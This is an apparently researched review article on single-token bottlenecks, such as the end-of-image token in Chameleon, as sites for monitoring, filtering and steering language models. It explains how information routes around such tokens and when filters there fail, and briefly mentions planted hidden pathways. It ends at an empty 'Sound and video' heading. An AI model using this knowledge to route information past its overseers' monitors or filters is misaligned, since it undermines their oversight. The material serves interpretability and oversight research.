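# Single-token information bottlenecks as places to monitor, filter and steer language models

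## What is a single-token information bottleneck, and how is one detected?

A single-token information bottleneck is a one-token position in a language model's input through which most of the information from one stretch of the input passes to later stretches. A token is the unit in which the model processes text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The usual candidates are tokens that mark structure, such as the full stop after a sentence or the marker after an image. Bottlenecks interest people in AI safety because a supervisor who knew of one could in principle watch, block or change what passes there and ignore thousands of other tokens. Whether that would work depends on how information moves inside a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models.

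### How information moves inside a transformer

Software first splits the input into tokens. In models that accept images, each image also becomes a sequence of tokens, often hundreds. The model gives each token a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer updates each vector by adding another vector to it. The running vector at a position is called its residual stream, and we write $h_i^l$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$.

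A layer has two parts. The feed-forward part works on each position separately and so cannot move anything from one token to another, a fact that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) relies on when tracing how a trigger phrase takes effect. Attention does the moving. From each residual stream the model computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and then

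$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} + M_{ij}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d} + M_{im}\right)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. The weight $A_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the shares for each $i$ sum to one. The result $o_i$, after one more matrix multiplication, goes into the residual stream at $i$. Every layer runs several such computations in parallel, called heads.

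The mask $M_{ij}$ is zero where $i$ may attend to $j$ and minus infinity where it may not, which makes the weight exactly zero. Most language models use a causal mask, which lets a token attend to itself and to earlier tokens but not to later ones. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the consequence in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, using one photograph and two questions. When the image came first, the internal states of the image tokens were the same whichever question followed (a cosine similarity of 1.000 at every layer). When the question came first, those states varied with the question, and their similarity fell to 0.825 by the last layer.

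A delimiter token, such as a full stop or a newline, marks a boundary in the input. Some delimiters are special tokens that the model's designers add to mark structure, such as the end of an image. Under a causal mask, a delimiter right after a segment can attend to the whole segment, and every later token can attend to the delimiter. The delimiter also has little content of its own, so it is a convenient place to store a summary of the segment, though the architecture doesn't require the model to put one there.

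### A near-cut in the graph of attention paths

We can picture the computation as a grid, with positions along the bottom and layers going up. Each cell holds one residual-stream vector. Vertical arrows show each layer passing a position's vector to the next layer, and diagonal arrows show attention carrying information from earlier positions to later ones.

Suppose a segment A, such as an image, is immediately followed by a delimiter D, and a later segment B asks a question about the image. Information from A can reach a token in B directly, if that token attends to A, or indirectly, through D or other tokens in between, including the first few tokens of B. In graph theory, a cut is a set of nodes whose removal leaves no path from one side to the other. A designer can make D a cut by masking all attention from tokens after D to tokens before it, which creates an enforced bottleneck. In a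 learned bottleneck, the other attention paths remain open, but the trained model sends most of the useful information through D. This makes D a near-cut, and the share of information that bypasses it can vary.

One example is the end-of-image token in Chameleon-7B, a model trained from scratch on images and text. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) found that blocking this one token hurt answers about an image more than blocking all the image's own tokens did. Blocking the image's own tokens still lowered a question-answering score from 0.51 to 0.40, so those tokens also passed on some information.

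The phrase "single token" is slightly misleading, because D has one vector per layer and tokens in B can read from it at several layers. In the study of language-switching triggers, the model read information from the trigger tokens at two critical layers, 0 and 17. A monitor that reads D only at layer 20 may miss something that B read at layer 5 and that D no longer holds. Editing D at layer 20 would not change what B had already read. An edit at layer 5 would come early enough, but it may be undone because D can attend to A again at layer 6.

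### What overseers want from it

In most of a neural network, tracing a cause through intermediate steps is unreliable. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but survival did not depend on the boulder. Dependence inside networks often fails to carry through intermediate steps in the same way. It does carry through if every causal path runs through the middle step and the first step can produce any value the middle one takes. Mueller calls a middle step that the information has to pass through a causal bottleneck, and sees no prior reason to expect one at the level of single neurons or attention heads. A delimiter column is a much coarser object, but it is easy to identify.

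Serra and colleagues similarly argue that a single gate makes it easier to trace how an image shapes the text, allows controlled steering, and could let developers confine some alignment work to one token. They also warn that a small manipulation of that token can change the output a great deal. Both attackers and supervisors could exploit this.

"Oversight" here covers three quite different uses.

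- **Monitoring** means reading the state at D and raising an alarm. The information has to be present there in a form that the monitor can decode. It does no harm if copies also travel elsewhere.
- **Filtering** means removing content at D so that B never receives it. Every route has to pass through D. One open side path defeats the filter, even if that path normally carries little.
- **Steering** means writing new content into D. The model has to act on what it reads there, and has to prefer it to whatever arrives by other routes. D need not be the only route.

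A token could hold a perfect summary of a document that no later token uses. That token would be suitable for monitoring but useless for filtering or steering. So a claim that a token is a bottleneck isn't much help unless the reader knows which test it is based on.

### The tests

The cheapest test is to look at the attention weights. For each layer, Serra and colleagues add up the weight that all tokens after the image give to position $j$, over all heads. Call this total $a_j$. Dividing it by the total for all positions up to the end-of-image token, at position $N$, gives the share of position $j$:

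$$\text{share}(j) = \frac{a_j}{\sum_{m \le N} a_m} .$$

A high attention share makes a token only a candidate bottleneck. The attention weight multiplies the value vector $v_j$, so if that vector is near zero or the same for every input, the attention carries no information about A. In Chameleon-7B, the last token of the image itself takes between 66% and 86% of this share in the middle and final layers, yet its state encodes almost nothing about what the picture shows. Serra and colleagues therefore require rich content as well as high attention. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reviews these tools and notes the old dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions at all.

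To look for content, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the state at D and predicts some property of A. High accuracy from a linear probe means that the information is linearly accessible in the state, in the wording of *Through the Bottleneck* (2026). A probe can also learn the task by itself instead of finding the answer in the state, so *Deneb-Vritra* asks for control tasks, typically the same probe trained on arbitrary labels. Serra and colleagues use a measure that needs no training. For each of $n$ images they take the 30 images whose states at a given token lie nearest, and count how many of those are also its neighbours in a reference grouping, such as images of the same animal. With $c_i$ for the count at image $i$, the score is the average fraction:

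$$\text{overlap} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{30\,n} .$$

A value of one means perfect agreement, and a value near zero means the state carries little or no information about the grouping. Either measure can support a monitor, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information the monitor finds.

Attention knockout removes arrows and measures the damage. Geva and colleagues introduced it in 2023, as *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) recounts, to find out where facts travel between positions. In the version that Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, use, the experimenter picks a route $r$, meaning a set of pairs of positions, and sets

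$$\hat{M}_{ij}^{(l)} = M_{ij}^{(l)} - \infty \quad \text{for every pair } (i,j) \text{ in } r .$$

The softmax then spreads the freed weight over the remaining tokens, and the experimenter compares accuracy with and without the block. *VLA-Trace* (2026) applies the block at all layers, at one layer, or across a window of neighbouring layers. It uses the window because information can get around a block at a single layer.

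Knockout tests whether information from A has to pass through D, which a filter at D requires. The resulting accuracy should be compared with the model's accuracy when it has no information from A. Salazar and colleagues measured this floor by removing the image. Their main model, Qwen3-VL-4B, still named the object correctly in 24.5% of synthetic pictures. If blocking D lowers accuracy to such a floor, little of the information that matters for the task was bypassing D, but if accuracy falls only halfway, a good deal of it was.

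The reverse experiment keeps the token and removes everything else, to test whether the token is sufficient. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, on puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set the states of all tokens except full stops and question marks to zero, one layer at a time. Accuracy stayed high at layers 7 to 11. The question mark alone could explain this result, because it ends the prompt in that example. If the model takes its answer from the last position, that position should be sufficient in late layers regardless of what the full stops hold.

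Salazar and colleagues ran a gentler version of this test. They gave the model an image of pure noise and replaced the states at the text tokens with those from a run with the real image. The model still answered correctly in at least 81.9% of cases on every task, so the text tokens alone held enough information about the image to answer in those cases. The test does not show whether the model relies on those tokens when the real image is also present.

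For actual use, the standard test is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the steps, which for a delimiter after an image come to this. Run the model on a picture of a cat and save the state at D. Run it again on a picture of a dog, with the same question, and partway through overwrite the state at D with the saved one. Then see whether the answer moves from dog to cat. Salazar and colleagues score the move as

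$$\text{restoration} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{dog}}}{p_{\text{cat}} - p_{\text{dog}}} ,$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer "cat": in the patched run, in the plain run with the dog, and in the plain run with the cat. Zero means the patch did nothing; one means it did as much as swapping the whole picture. The rest of the run still contains a dog, so a high score means that the model goes by D when D and the other routes disagree. This is the evidence that steering needs.

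However, a patch only tests the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where the model processes the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates where it keeps track of the language. Similarly, a delimiter that passes a cat-and-dog test may carry no information about the number of animals or the text on a sign.

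### Unnatural states and leaks

Deleting a state by setting it to zero may make the later layers fail just because the model probably never produced an all-zero vector at that position in training. Mueller writes that researchers generally do not consider zeroing principled, except for units whose normal value is zero, and the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns of noisy results. The common alternatives, which *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents alongside zeroing, are to replace the state with its average over a dataset or with the state from another input. But an average can also be a state that never normally occurs. For example, if the values of two neurons always lie on a circle, their average can be the centre, which is not on the circle.

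The choice of replacement also changes the size of the effect. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that wrong content disrupted the model substantially more than missing content did. Chauhan and colleagues found that GPT-2 did well when the question mark was the only non-zero token at layer 4, but badly when everything except the full stops was left intact, even though the question mark's state was untouched in both cases. They suspect that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. If so, keep-only tests can overstate what a token contributes in a normal run, where the other tokens also receive attention.

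Knockout has a milder form of the same problem. If D normally takes half of a token's attention, masking D doubles all the other weights. Some of the damage may then come from this distortion rather than from lost information. As a control, Abhinandan and colleagues also blocked a random stretch of text of the same size, which changed accuracy by at most 0.008. But some delimiters attract so much attention that a fair control would have to be another token with a similar share, and there may not be one.

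Patching is less prone to this problem but not free of it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that several common interventions create states unlike those the model produces naturally. This is often harmless, but an unnatural state can activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use and so produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such hidden pathways in four language models and found that a patched state's distance from its nearest natural neighbour did not reliably reveal them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of the problem, although an optimised search in Qwen2.5-7B did find candidates. Copying one token's whole state from a real run is about the safest form of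 patching, because the vector itself is natural and only its context is mismatched.

The other pitfall is that information can leak around a blocked connection. Abhinandan and colleagues stopped the answer position of Qwen3-VL-8B from attending to the question at all 36 layers. On 250 yes/no items with the question placed last, accuracy fell only from 0.588 to 0.532, because the answer position could still attend to the tokens between the question and the answer, which had already attended to the question. Knocking out one connection therefore measures only what it adds to the indirect routes. To test a delimiter, experimenters have to stop all later tokens from attending to it, and even then A's content may reach B through other, unblocked tokens. The prompt's special tokens are the ones most worth testing in a search for single-token bottlenecks, but Salazar and colleagues left them unblocked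 in their knockouts and acknowledge that visual information could have flowed through them.

### A toy example with two routes

Suppose segment A holds one bit, $x = +1$ or $x = -1$, such as whether a picture shows a weapon. Both D and an ordinary later token T receive the bit from A. The answer position computes $s = 2x_D + x_T$ and answers according to the sign of $s$. Blocking a token sets its term to zero. The experiments give the following results for $x = +1$.

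| Experiment | $s$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2 + 1 = 3 | Right |
| Block D | 0 + 1 = 1 | Right |
| Block T | 2 + 0 = 2 | Right |
| Block both | 0 + 0 = 0 | Coin toss |
| Patch D from a run with $x = -1$ | −2 + 1 = −1 | Flips |
| Patch T from a run with $x = -1$ | 2 − 1 = 1 | Right |

In this model, monitoring and steering both work at D, but filtering does not, because the model can still get the bit from T after it is erased at D. A researcher who only patched D might miss this and conclude that a filter belongs there. Blocking D alone would also mislead, since it would suggest that D does not matter even though the answer follows D whenever D and T disagree.

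*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves the general point for contributions that add up. Deleting a contribution moves the score by its level in the current run, while patching it moves the score by the difference between its levels in the two runs, and neither number bounds the other. For D above, the level is 2 and the difference is 4, and the margin of 3 happens to lie between them. Khemais also builds cases, for any number of carriers above one, where patching any single carrier flips the answer but deleting any single carrier does not. Each carrier contributes −½ in the receiving run and +1 in the donor run, and the receiving run's total score is −1. Patching one carrier adds 1½, which makes the score positive, while deleting one adds only ½, which leaves it negative.

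Philosophers call this overdetermination. In Mueller's example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle would still break if either rock were taken away. Mueller pointed out in 2024 that nobody had yet shown a clean case in a large language model, because parallel contributions usually add up, so removing any one has some effect. In the toy model, blocking D lowers the score from 3 to 1 but does not change accuracy. Experimenters who record the score, or the probability of the right answer, can detect redundancy that does not show up in accuracy.

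Salazar and colleagues have since found something close to the toy pattern in Qwen3-VL-4B. When the model names an object in a natural photograph, the last token can attend to the image tokens directly or to the question's tokens, which have already attended to the image. When patching put the two routes in conflict, the answer matched the image tokens in 96.7% of cases. Yet blocking the direct route raised accuracy by 1.4 points, and blocking the path from image to question lowered it by only 2.7 points. Without the image, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 9.6%.

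Testing a claim that everything passes through one token requires blocking combinations of routes, and $n$ candidate routes have $2^n$ combinations. Mueller considers an exhaustive search hopeless and suggests a greedy one. Mueller also suggests routinely injecting a component's content where it is absent, as well as removing it where it is present, which takes less computation.

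## In which multimodal models does one token carry the image?

The clearest case of a single-token bottleneck comes from Chameleon and Emu3, two families of open models from 2024 that can read and produce images and text. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra et al., NeurIPS 2025) tested them alongside four models of other designs. In Chameleon, most of the image information that reaches the text passes through the special token that marks the end of the image. In Emu3, a good part of it does. Blocking that token in the other four models changes almost nothing.

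The two groups differ in how they were built. Chameleon and Emu3 are native multimodal models, trained from scratch on images and text together, without starting from a pretrained language model or an image encoder already trained to match pictures with captions. The other four are adapted models, each built from a pretrained language model. LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Pixtral-12B accept images but write only text, while Janus-1.3B and VILA-U can also generate images. All six mark the end of an image with a special token.

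Emu3's developers released separate versions for generating and understanding images. Serra and colleagues wanted a single model that did both, so they fine-tuned the generating version on about 187,500 questions, captions and instructions before comparing it with other models. This extra training may have changed how the model passes on image information.

### Images and text in separate regions

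Serra and colleagues first asked whether image tokens and text tokens have similar internal states. Using 10,000 captioned photographs from the Flickr30k dataset, they computed the cosine similarity between the residual-stream vectors of image tokens and those of text tokens at each layer. A value of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

The median similarity stayed below 0.10 in every layer of both Chameleon models, which have 7 and 34 billion parameters. It started at about 0.2 in both Emu3 and LLaVA, then fell to zero in Emu3's last layers and rose to 0.5 in LLaVA. Janus, Pixtral and VILA-U behaved like LLaVA.

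Clustering the vectors only by their position in vector space, without image or text labels, gave the same result. In Chameleon and Emu3, every cluster contained only image tokens or only text tokens at every layer, for a homogeneity score of 1. LLaVA's score fell from almost 1 to about 0.6 in the later layers, where some clusters contained both kinds of token.

Separation alone doesn't prove that there is a bottleneck. Attention multiplies each state by learned matrices before using it, so it could in principle pass information from an image token to a text token even if their states lie in quite different regions. But somewhere the model has to make the picture's content usable for writing text. In LLaVA this could happen gradually at the image tokens, as their states drift towards those of the text. Chameleon and Emu3 show no such drift, so it made sense to look elsewhere.

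### Attention and content

Serra and colleagues next used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 each of 100 kinds of animal, and followed each one with the words "This animal is a". They measured what share of the text's attention to the image part of the prompt went to each token in that part. These shares exclude attention between text tokens, so a token with a 50% share may still receive only a little of the text's total attention.

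In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token received 40% to 50% of this attention between layers 2 and 6, and its share stayed above 15% to 20% in the second half of the 32 layers. In Emu3, its share exceeded 30% to 40% after layer 10. In LLaVA, it received 10% to 20% up to layer 13 and less than 10% after that, with the rest spread over the image's own tokens.

Text also attended strongly to tokens other than the end-of-image token. In Chameleon-7B, it attended strongly to the 32nd image token in layers 5 to 10, and even more strongly to the last image token in the middle and final layers. In Emu3, a handful of tokens that give the image's dimensions received 10% to 40% of the attention before layer 17 and again after layer 30.

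The end-of-image token differs from the other tokens in how much it encodes about the image's subject. Serra and colleagues measured this by neighbourhood overlap, the share of an image's nearest neighbours, judged by a token's representation, that show the same kind of animal. With 100 kinds of animal in equal numbers, chance would give about 0.01. At the end-of-image token, the overlap rose sharply after the first few layers, passed 0.4 in Chameleon-7B and 0.25 in Emu3, and stayed high. It stayed near zero at the 32nd token, at the last image token and at Emu3's size tokens. In Chameleon-34B, the end-of-image token passed 0.4 after layer 16, while every other token remained below 0.25.

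The ordinary image tokens in Chameleon and Emu3 held some of this content in the early layers and gradually lost it after layer 10. Serra and colleagues scored each position separately and averaged the scores, so they could have missed information spread thinly over a thousand tokens. However, Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, pooled the states of all of Chameleon's image tokens before training a probe to tell 31 concepts apart, and they found a similar pattern. The probe's accuracy was low at the input, peaked at layer 8 and then declined.

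LLaVA showed the reverse pattern. Its ordinary image tokens kept an overlap above 0.4 throughout, while the end-of-image token started at around 0.2 and fell below 0.1. When Serra and colleagues grouped COCO photographs by the meaning of their captions instead of using the animal labels, the results for all three models were much the same.

Janus only partly fits this pattern. Its end-of-image token and its ordinary image tokens all carry a lot of information about the picture from the earliest layers, yet blocking the end-of-image token barely affects Janus's performance. A monitor could probably detect the picture's subject at that token, but a filter there would be useless.

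### The cost of blocking the token

The knockout experiments blocked attention in two ways, each tested on 2,000 examples per dataset. One stopped all text tokens from attending to the end-of-image token. The other stopped them from attending to the image's own tokens but still let them attend to the end-of-image token. VQAv2 is a set of questions about photographs, scored by agreement with human answers. COCO is used here as a captioning task, scored by similarity to human captions.

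| Model | VQAv2, no block | VQAv2, end token blocked | VQAv2, image tokens blocked | COCO, no block | COCO, end token blocked | COCO, image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
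| Janus | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VILA-U | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

Chameleon-7B's captions became almost worthless when the text could not attend to the end-of-image token, even though it could still attend to every token of the image itself. The effect was even clearer on animal photographs, where blocking that token cut the neighbourhood overlap at the model's output from 0.46 to 0.01, which is roughly chance. Blocking the image tokens instead left the overlap at 0.47. So the end-of-image token was both necessary and sufficient for identifying which animal a picture shows.

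The single token was not enough for every task. Blocking the image's own tokens cut the COCO caption score by nearly half and the Flickr30k caption score from 0.34 to 0.17. A caption needs more than the name of an animal, and some of that extra detail seems to bypass the single token. This is a concern for anyone supervising a model through that token, because details such as a line of small print may matter more than the picture's main subject.

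The captions seem a better guide than the VQAv2 score of 0.25, because models can get some VQAv2 questions right by guessing. Serra and colleagues don't give the score Chameleon would get with no access to the picture, and no run blocked both routes in Chameleon or Emu3. But Pixtral and VILA-U still scored 0.37 and 0.39 when their captions showed that they had almost no access to the picture. With the end-of-image token blocked, Chameleon-34B fell from 0.59 to 0.39 on VQAv2, while its COCO caption score fell from 0.47 to 0.01. Much of the remaining VQAv2 score in both Chameleon models was probably guesswork. LLaVA and Janus scored 0.00 on VQAv2 with the image tokens blocked, which is worse than guessing should be, so the block probably broke their answers as well as hiding the picture.

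Another result seems to conflict with the idea that one token acts as the gate while many others are idle. Blocking only the last image token in Chameleon-7B, which draws up to 86% of the attention but holds almost no image meaning, lowered VQAv2 from 0.51 to 0.42 and COCO from 0.48 to 0.32. That is about four-fifths of the damage from blocking the entire image. Serra and colleagues conclude that no special token other than the end-of-image token plays a significant role. This holds for Chameleon-34B, where the same block lowered each score by only 0.01, but it looks too strong for the 7B model. Perhaps the last image token carries information that neither animal labels nor captions pick up, or perhaps blocking it disrupted the processing of the text by shifting the attention it normally receives to other tokens. If the second explanation is right, part of the damage from blocking the end-of-image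 token could have the same cause.

In Emu3, only part of the image information passes through the end-of-image token. Blocking that token cut the caption scores by about half, but it lowered the VQAv2 score only from 0.57 to 0.48, and the animal score from 0.35 to 0.24. Blocking the image's own tokens instead lowered the VQAv2 score more, to 0.42. Erasing an image at the end-of-image token would therefore leave Emu3 able to answer most questions about the picture as well as before. The 0.09 drop on VQAv2 may understate how much the model normally relies on the token, since the remaining routes could have made up for part of the loss.

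### Three possible causes

Serra and colleagues suggest three reasons why a gate forms in some models.

One possible reason is the output objective. A model that generates images has to predict the next piece of the image at every image token, so the states there must serve image generation and can't simply become text-like. The end-of-image token is also the first position after the picture where the model has to predict text. That may be why a usable summary of the image ends up there, although Serra and colleagues don't test this idea. It would also explain why the last image token carries so little information, since the next token is always the end-of-image token, which leaves little to predict.

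Another is training history. A model trained on images and text together from the start can develop a separate region for each. An adapted model already has a rich internal geometry for text, and its developers then train it to fit images into that geometry.

The remaining candidate is the image tokenizer, which turns a picture into tokens. Chameleon and Emu3 use a VQ-GAN, which replaces each small patch with the closest entry in a fixed codebook. The resulting tokens describe local appearance rather than meaning. LLaVA and Janus read images through SigLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, so their image tokens already carry something close to language. The more image tokens differ from text tokens, the more useful it is to have a dedicated point of transfer between them.

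The six models can't separate these causes, because the relevant traits mostly come together.

| Model | From scratch on images and text | Generates images | Image tokens describe | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Yes | Yes | Local appearance | Yes |
| Emu3 | Yes | Yes | Local appearance | Partial |
| VILA-U | No | Yes | Text-aligned features | No |
| Janus | No | Yes | Text-aligned features | No |
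| LLaVA | No | No | Text-aligned features | No |
| Pixtral | No | No | Features from its own encoder | No |

Janus and VILA-U were also trained with a loss on image tokens, but neither has a gate, so learning to generate images is not sufficient to produce one. Training from scratch and low-level tokens always occur together in this sample, so either alone might produce the gate, or both might be needed. The sample also doesn't show that image generation is necessary, because it contains no model trained from scratch to produce only text. Serra and colleagues present the three factors as a hypothesis, but they go on to call the gate "a structural consequence of jointly training a multimodal generator with low-level image tokenization", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The architecture doesn't make the gate unavoidable either, since Chameleon and Emu3 learned to do largely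 without it when Serra and colleagues masked the token during fine-tuning.

The obvious experiment is to vary one trait at a time, and a suitable model now exists. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a text model that its developers extended to images with the tokenizer of Emu3.5, Emu3's successor. That tokenizer was trained only to reconstruct pixels, with no objective that ties images to text. A 512 by 512 pixel image becomes 1,024 codes, with a marker at the end of each row and another at the end of the image. If the end-of-image marker is a gate, then a model can develop one without being trained from scratch. If it isn't, then low-level tokens are not sufficient to produce one. The row markers should be tested too, since they are also delimiters and could carry some of the image information.

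Ogata and Nakashima provide some indirect evidence on the tokenizer. They studied Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that has no separate image encoder and receives image patches after only light processing. A probe on the image tokens identified the concept in the picture 8.4% of the time at the input and 95.5% at layer 21, so the model works out the picture's meaning in its own layers. The states of the image tokens also move towards those of the text. The overlap between the main directions of variation in image and text states rose from 0.06, about what random directions would give, to 0.53 at layer 19, where 1 means that the two sets of directions span the same space. In Chameleon this overlap never exceeded 0.091. Low-level input therefore doesn't always keep images and text apart. If a gate depends on that separation, Gemma 4 12B may well not have one, although nobody seems to have checked.

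### Newer native models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the end-of-image token in a native multimodal model released in 2025 or 2026. The evidence for a learned image bottleneck comes from Chameleon and Emu3.

Researchers now use the word "native" in a wider sense than Serra and colleagues do. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey, covers models that output only text, such as Kimi K2.5, which also has a dedicated image encoder. *PACE* (2026) applies the word to models without such an encoder, including one that its developers built on the text model Qwen3-1.7B. BAGEL and Janus-Pro can both understand and generate images, but according to *Where a New Concept Must Enter* (2026) they too have text-model backbones, Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama model respectively. Lacking an image encoder or being able to generate images does not by itself make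 a model native in Serra and colleagues' sense.

Another experiment by Ogata and Nakashima comes closest to a new test. They added heavy noise to the states of all image tokens after one layer, left every other token alone, and asked the model whether the thing in the picture was alive. If the noise makes no difference from some layer on, the model must already have copied what it needs to other positions. Without noise, Chameleon answered correctly 87.1% of the time. Noise at any layer from 0 to 7 reduced accuracy to 64.5%, the same score as always giving the more common answer. Accuracy rose quickly when the noise was added at later layers, reaching 68.5% at layer 8, 80.6% at layer 10 and 91.1% at layer 11.

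This fits well with the end-of-image token acting as a gate. Serra and colleagues found that copying that token's state from another picture begins to change Chameleon's answer at roughly 30% of the model's depth, which in the 7B model is also around layer 10. The image tokens' content seems to have moved to the end-of-image token by then, and the text tokens seem to keep drawing on it afterwards. If so, much of the transfer from the end-of-image token to the text happens after layers 2 to 6, where that token's share of attention is highest. But Ogata and Nakashima did not test the end-of-image token itself, and their noise experiment alone would give the same result if the content had moved to the words of the question. Their question about the picture was also very coarse.

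In Gemma 4 12B, the handover comes later. Noise up to layer 22 reduced accuracy to the floor, while noise from layer 24 on left it at 95% or higher. Changing the noise strength fourfold did not move this boundary. It is unknown where the content goes at that point.

To improve efficiency, *PACE* drops three-quarters of the image tokens in stages after the first few layers. Its own 2B model went from 69.7 to 70.7 on the general benchmark MMBench, while Qwen3-VL, which has an image encoder, fell from 78.4 to 69.1. On the mathematical picture puzzles of MathVista, the 2B model lost 10% of its score and Qwen3-VL lost 44%. An end marker that had absorbed the image early on could explain why the 2B model lost less, but *PACE* favours the explanation that neighbouring patches are redundant.

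*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied directions in BAGEL's states rather than token positions. It reports that a probe along a single direction was right 70% to 74% of the time in layers 25 to 27, but that pushing the states along that direction did not reliably change the answers. Janus shows the same gap between reading and steering at its end-of-image token.

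### How adapted models pass on the image

Most research on image-to-text transfer studies adapted models, and it typically finds that many tokens relay the image information. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) blocked attention between the image, the question and the last position of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. Image information reached the question tokens at two separate depths, and those tokens then passed it to the last position. Blocking direct attention from the last position to the image made little difference, except for questions about an object's attributes.

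Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found that the text of a request can hold a summary of the picture. They asked InternVL2-76B, a large adapted model, to describe 80 COCO photographs, with the same request each time. The wording contained no information about any photograph, and its tokens made up less than 5% of the prompt, but they received over 60% of the attention from the words the model generated.

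Kaduri and colleagues then stopped the generated words from attending to the image, so image information could reach those words only through the request's tokens. The model still named the main objects and some spatial relations. The researchers had a language model compare the objects in the new description with those in the original, which gave an F1 score of 0.4. F1 combines the share of the original objects that reappear with the share of the new objects that were in the original. Even undisturbed descriptions scored only about 0.8, because the comparing model often couldn't determine whether two phrases meant the same object. So the request's tokens alone recovered about half of what the test could measure.

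When Kaduri and colleagues instead stopped the request's tokens from attending to the image, the score fell to zero, even though the generated tokens could still attend to the whole image. They take this as proof that the model needs the summary. But the outputs were no longer meaningful, so the block may have disrupted more than the flow of image information.

The summary is fairly compact. Kaduri and colleagues shortened the context to a twentieth of its original size and kept 96% of the performance on visual questions. But the summary leaves out fine detail. When the model describes the colour or shape of a particular object, the words it generates attend directly to the part of the image that shows it, so a filter that covered only the request's tokens would miss this detail.

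Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, narrowed the search to a few positions. They studied ten adapted models on one task, naming the main object in a photograph in a single word. Switching off one attention head at a time revealed little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older relative of the LLaVA model above, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect in four cases out of five. So they switched off many random groups of heads and fitted a linear model,

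$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^{\top}\theta + b ,$$

where each entry of $x$ is 1 if a head can read the image and 0 if it can't, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the predicted score of the correct word, scaled so that 0 means no head can read the image and 1 means all can. The coefficients in $\theta$ then show how much each head contributes. This worked well, with the linear model explaining more than 77% of the variance on average in every model.

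Kim and colleagues kept the smallest set of top-ranked heads that preserved at least 80% of the score, then blocked the flow from the image to one text token at a time. The score depended mainly on the flow to the role tokens, which make up the label that opens the model's turn, and to the final token, the colon after that label. Blocking the flow to the words of the question hardly changed the score. LLaVA-1.5-7B splits the label and colon into five tokens. When only three of these could receive image information, 97.7% (±1.8 points) of the score remained.

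That is about as concentrated as anything in Chameleon, but the 97.7% is relative to the score with only the selected heads, so the share of the full score could be as low as about 78%. Also, one of the three positions is where the model produces its answer, and in any model the information that determines a one-word answer has to reach that position. A monitor there would mostly reveal what the model is about to output, not what else is in the picture.

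Kim and colleagues find no significant transfer of image information to the question, which appears to contradict Kaduri and colleagues. The tasks differ, and a full description needs more image information than a one-word answer. A simpler explanation may also lie in how the tokens were grouped. Kaduri and colleagues divide the sequence into image, query and generated tokens, with no separate category for role tokens. If their query tokens included the role label and the other markers around the request, some of the summary they found may have been in the positions that Kim and colleagues identified. Nobody seems to have rerun the description task with the role tokens separated from the question tokens.

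Adapted models use their image delimiters to tell images apart. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling*, studied prompts with several images in Qwen2.5-VL and similar models. Each image's tokens attend strongly to that image's own delimiter, so they all receive the same added vector, which marks them as belonging to that image. Removing the delimiters lowered performance by about 10 percentage points. This drop doesn't show that a delimiter is a bottleneck, because a delimiter can be important to a model without carrying much of the image.

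### Sound and video

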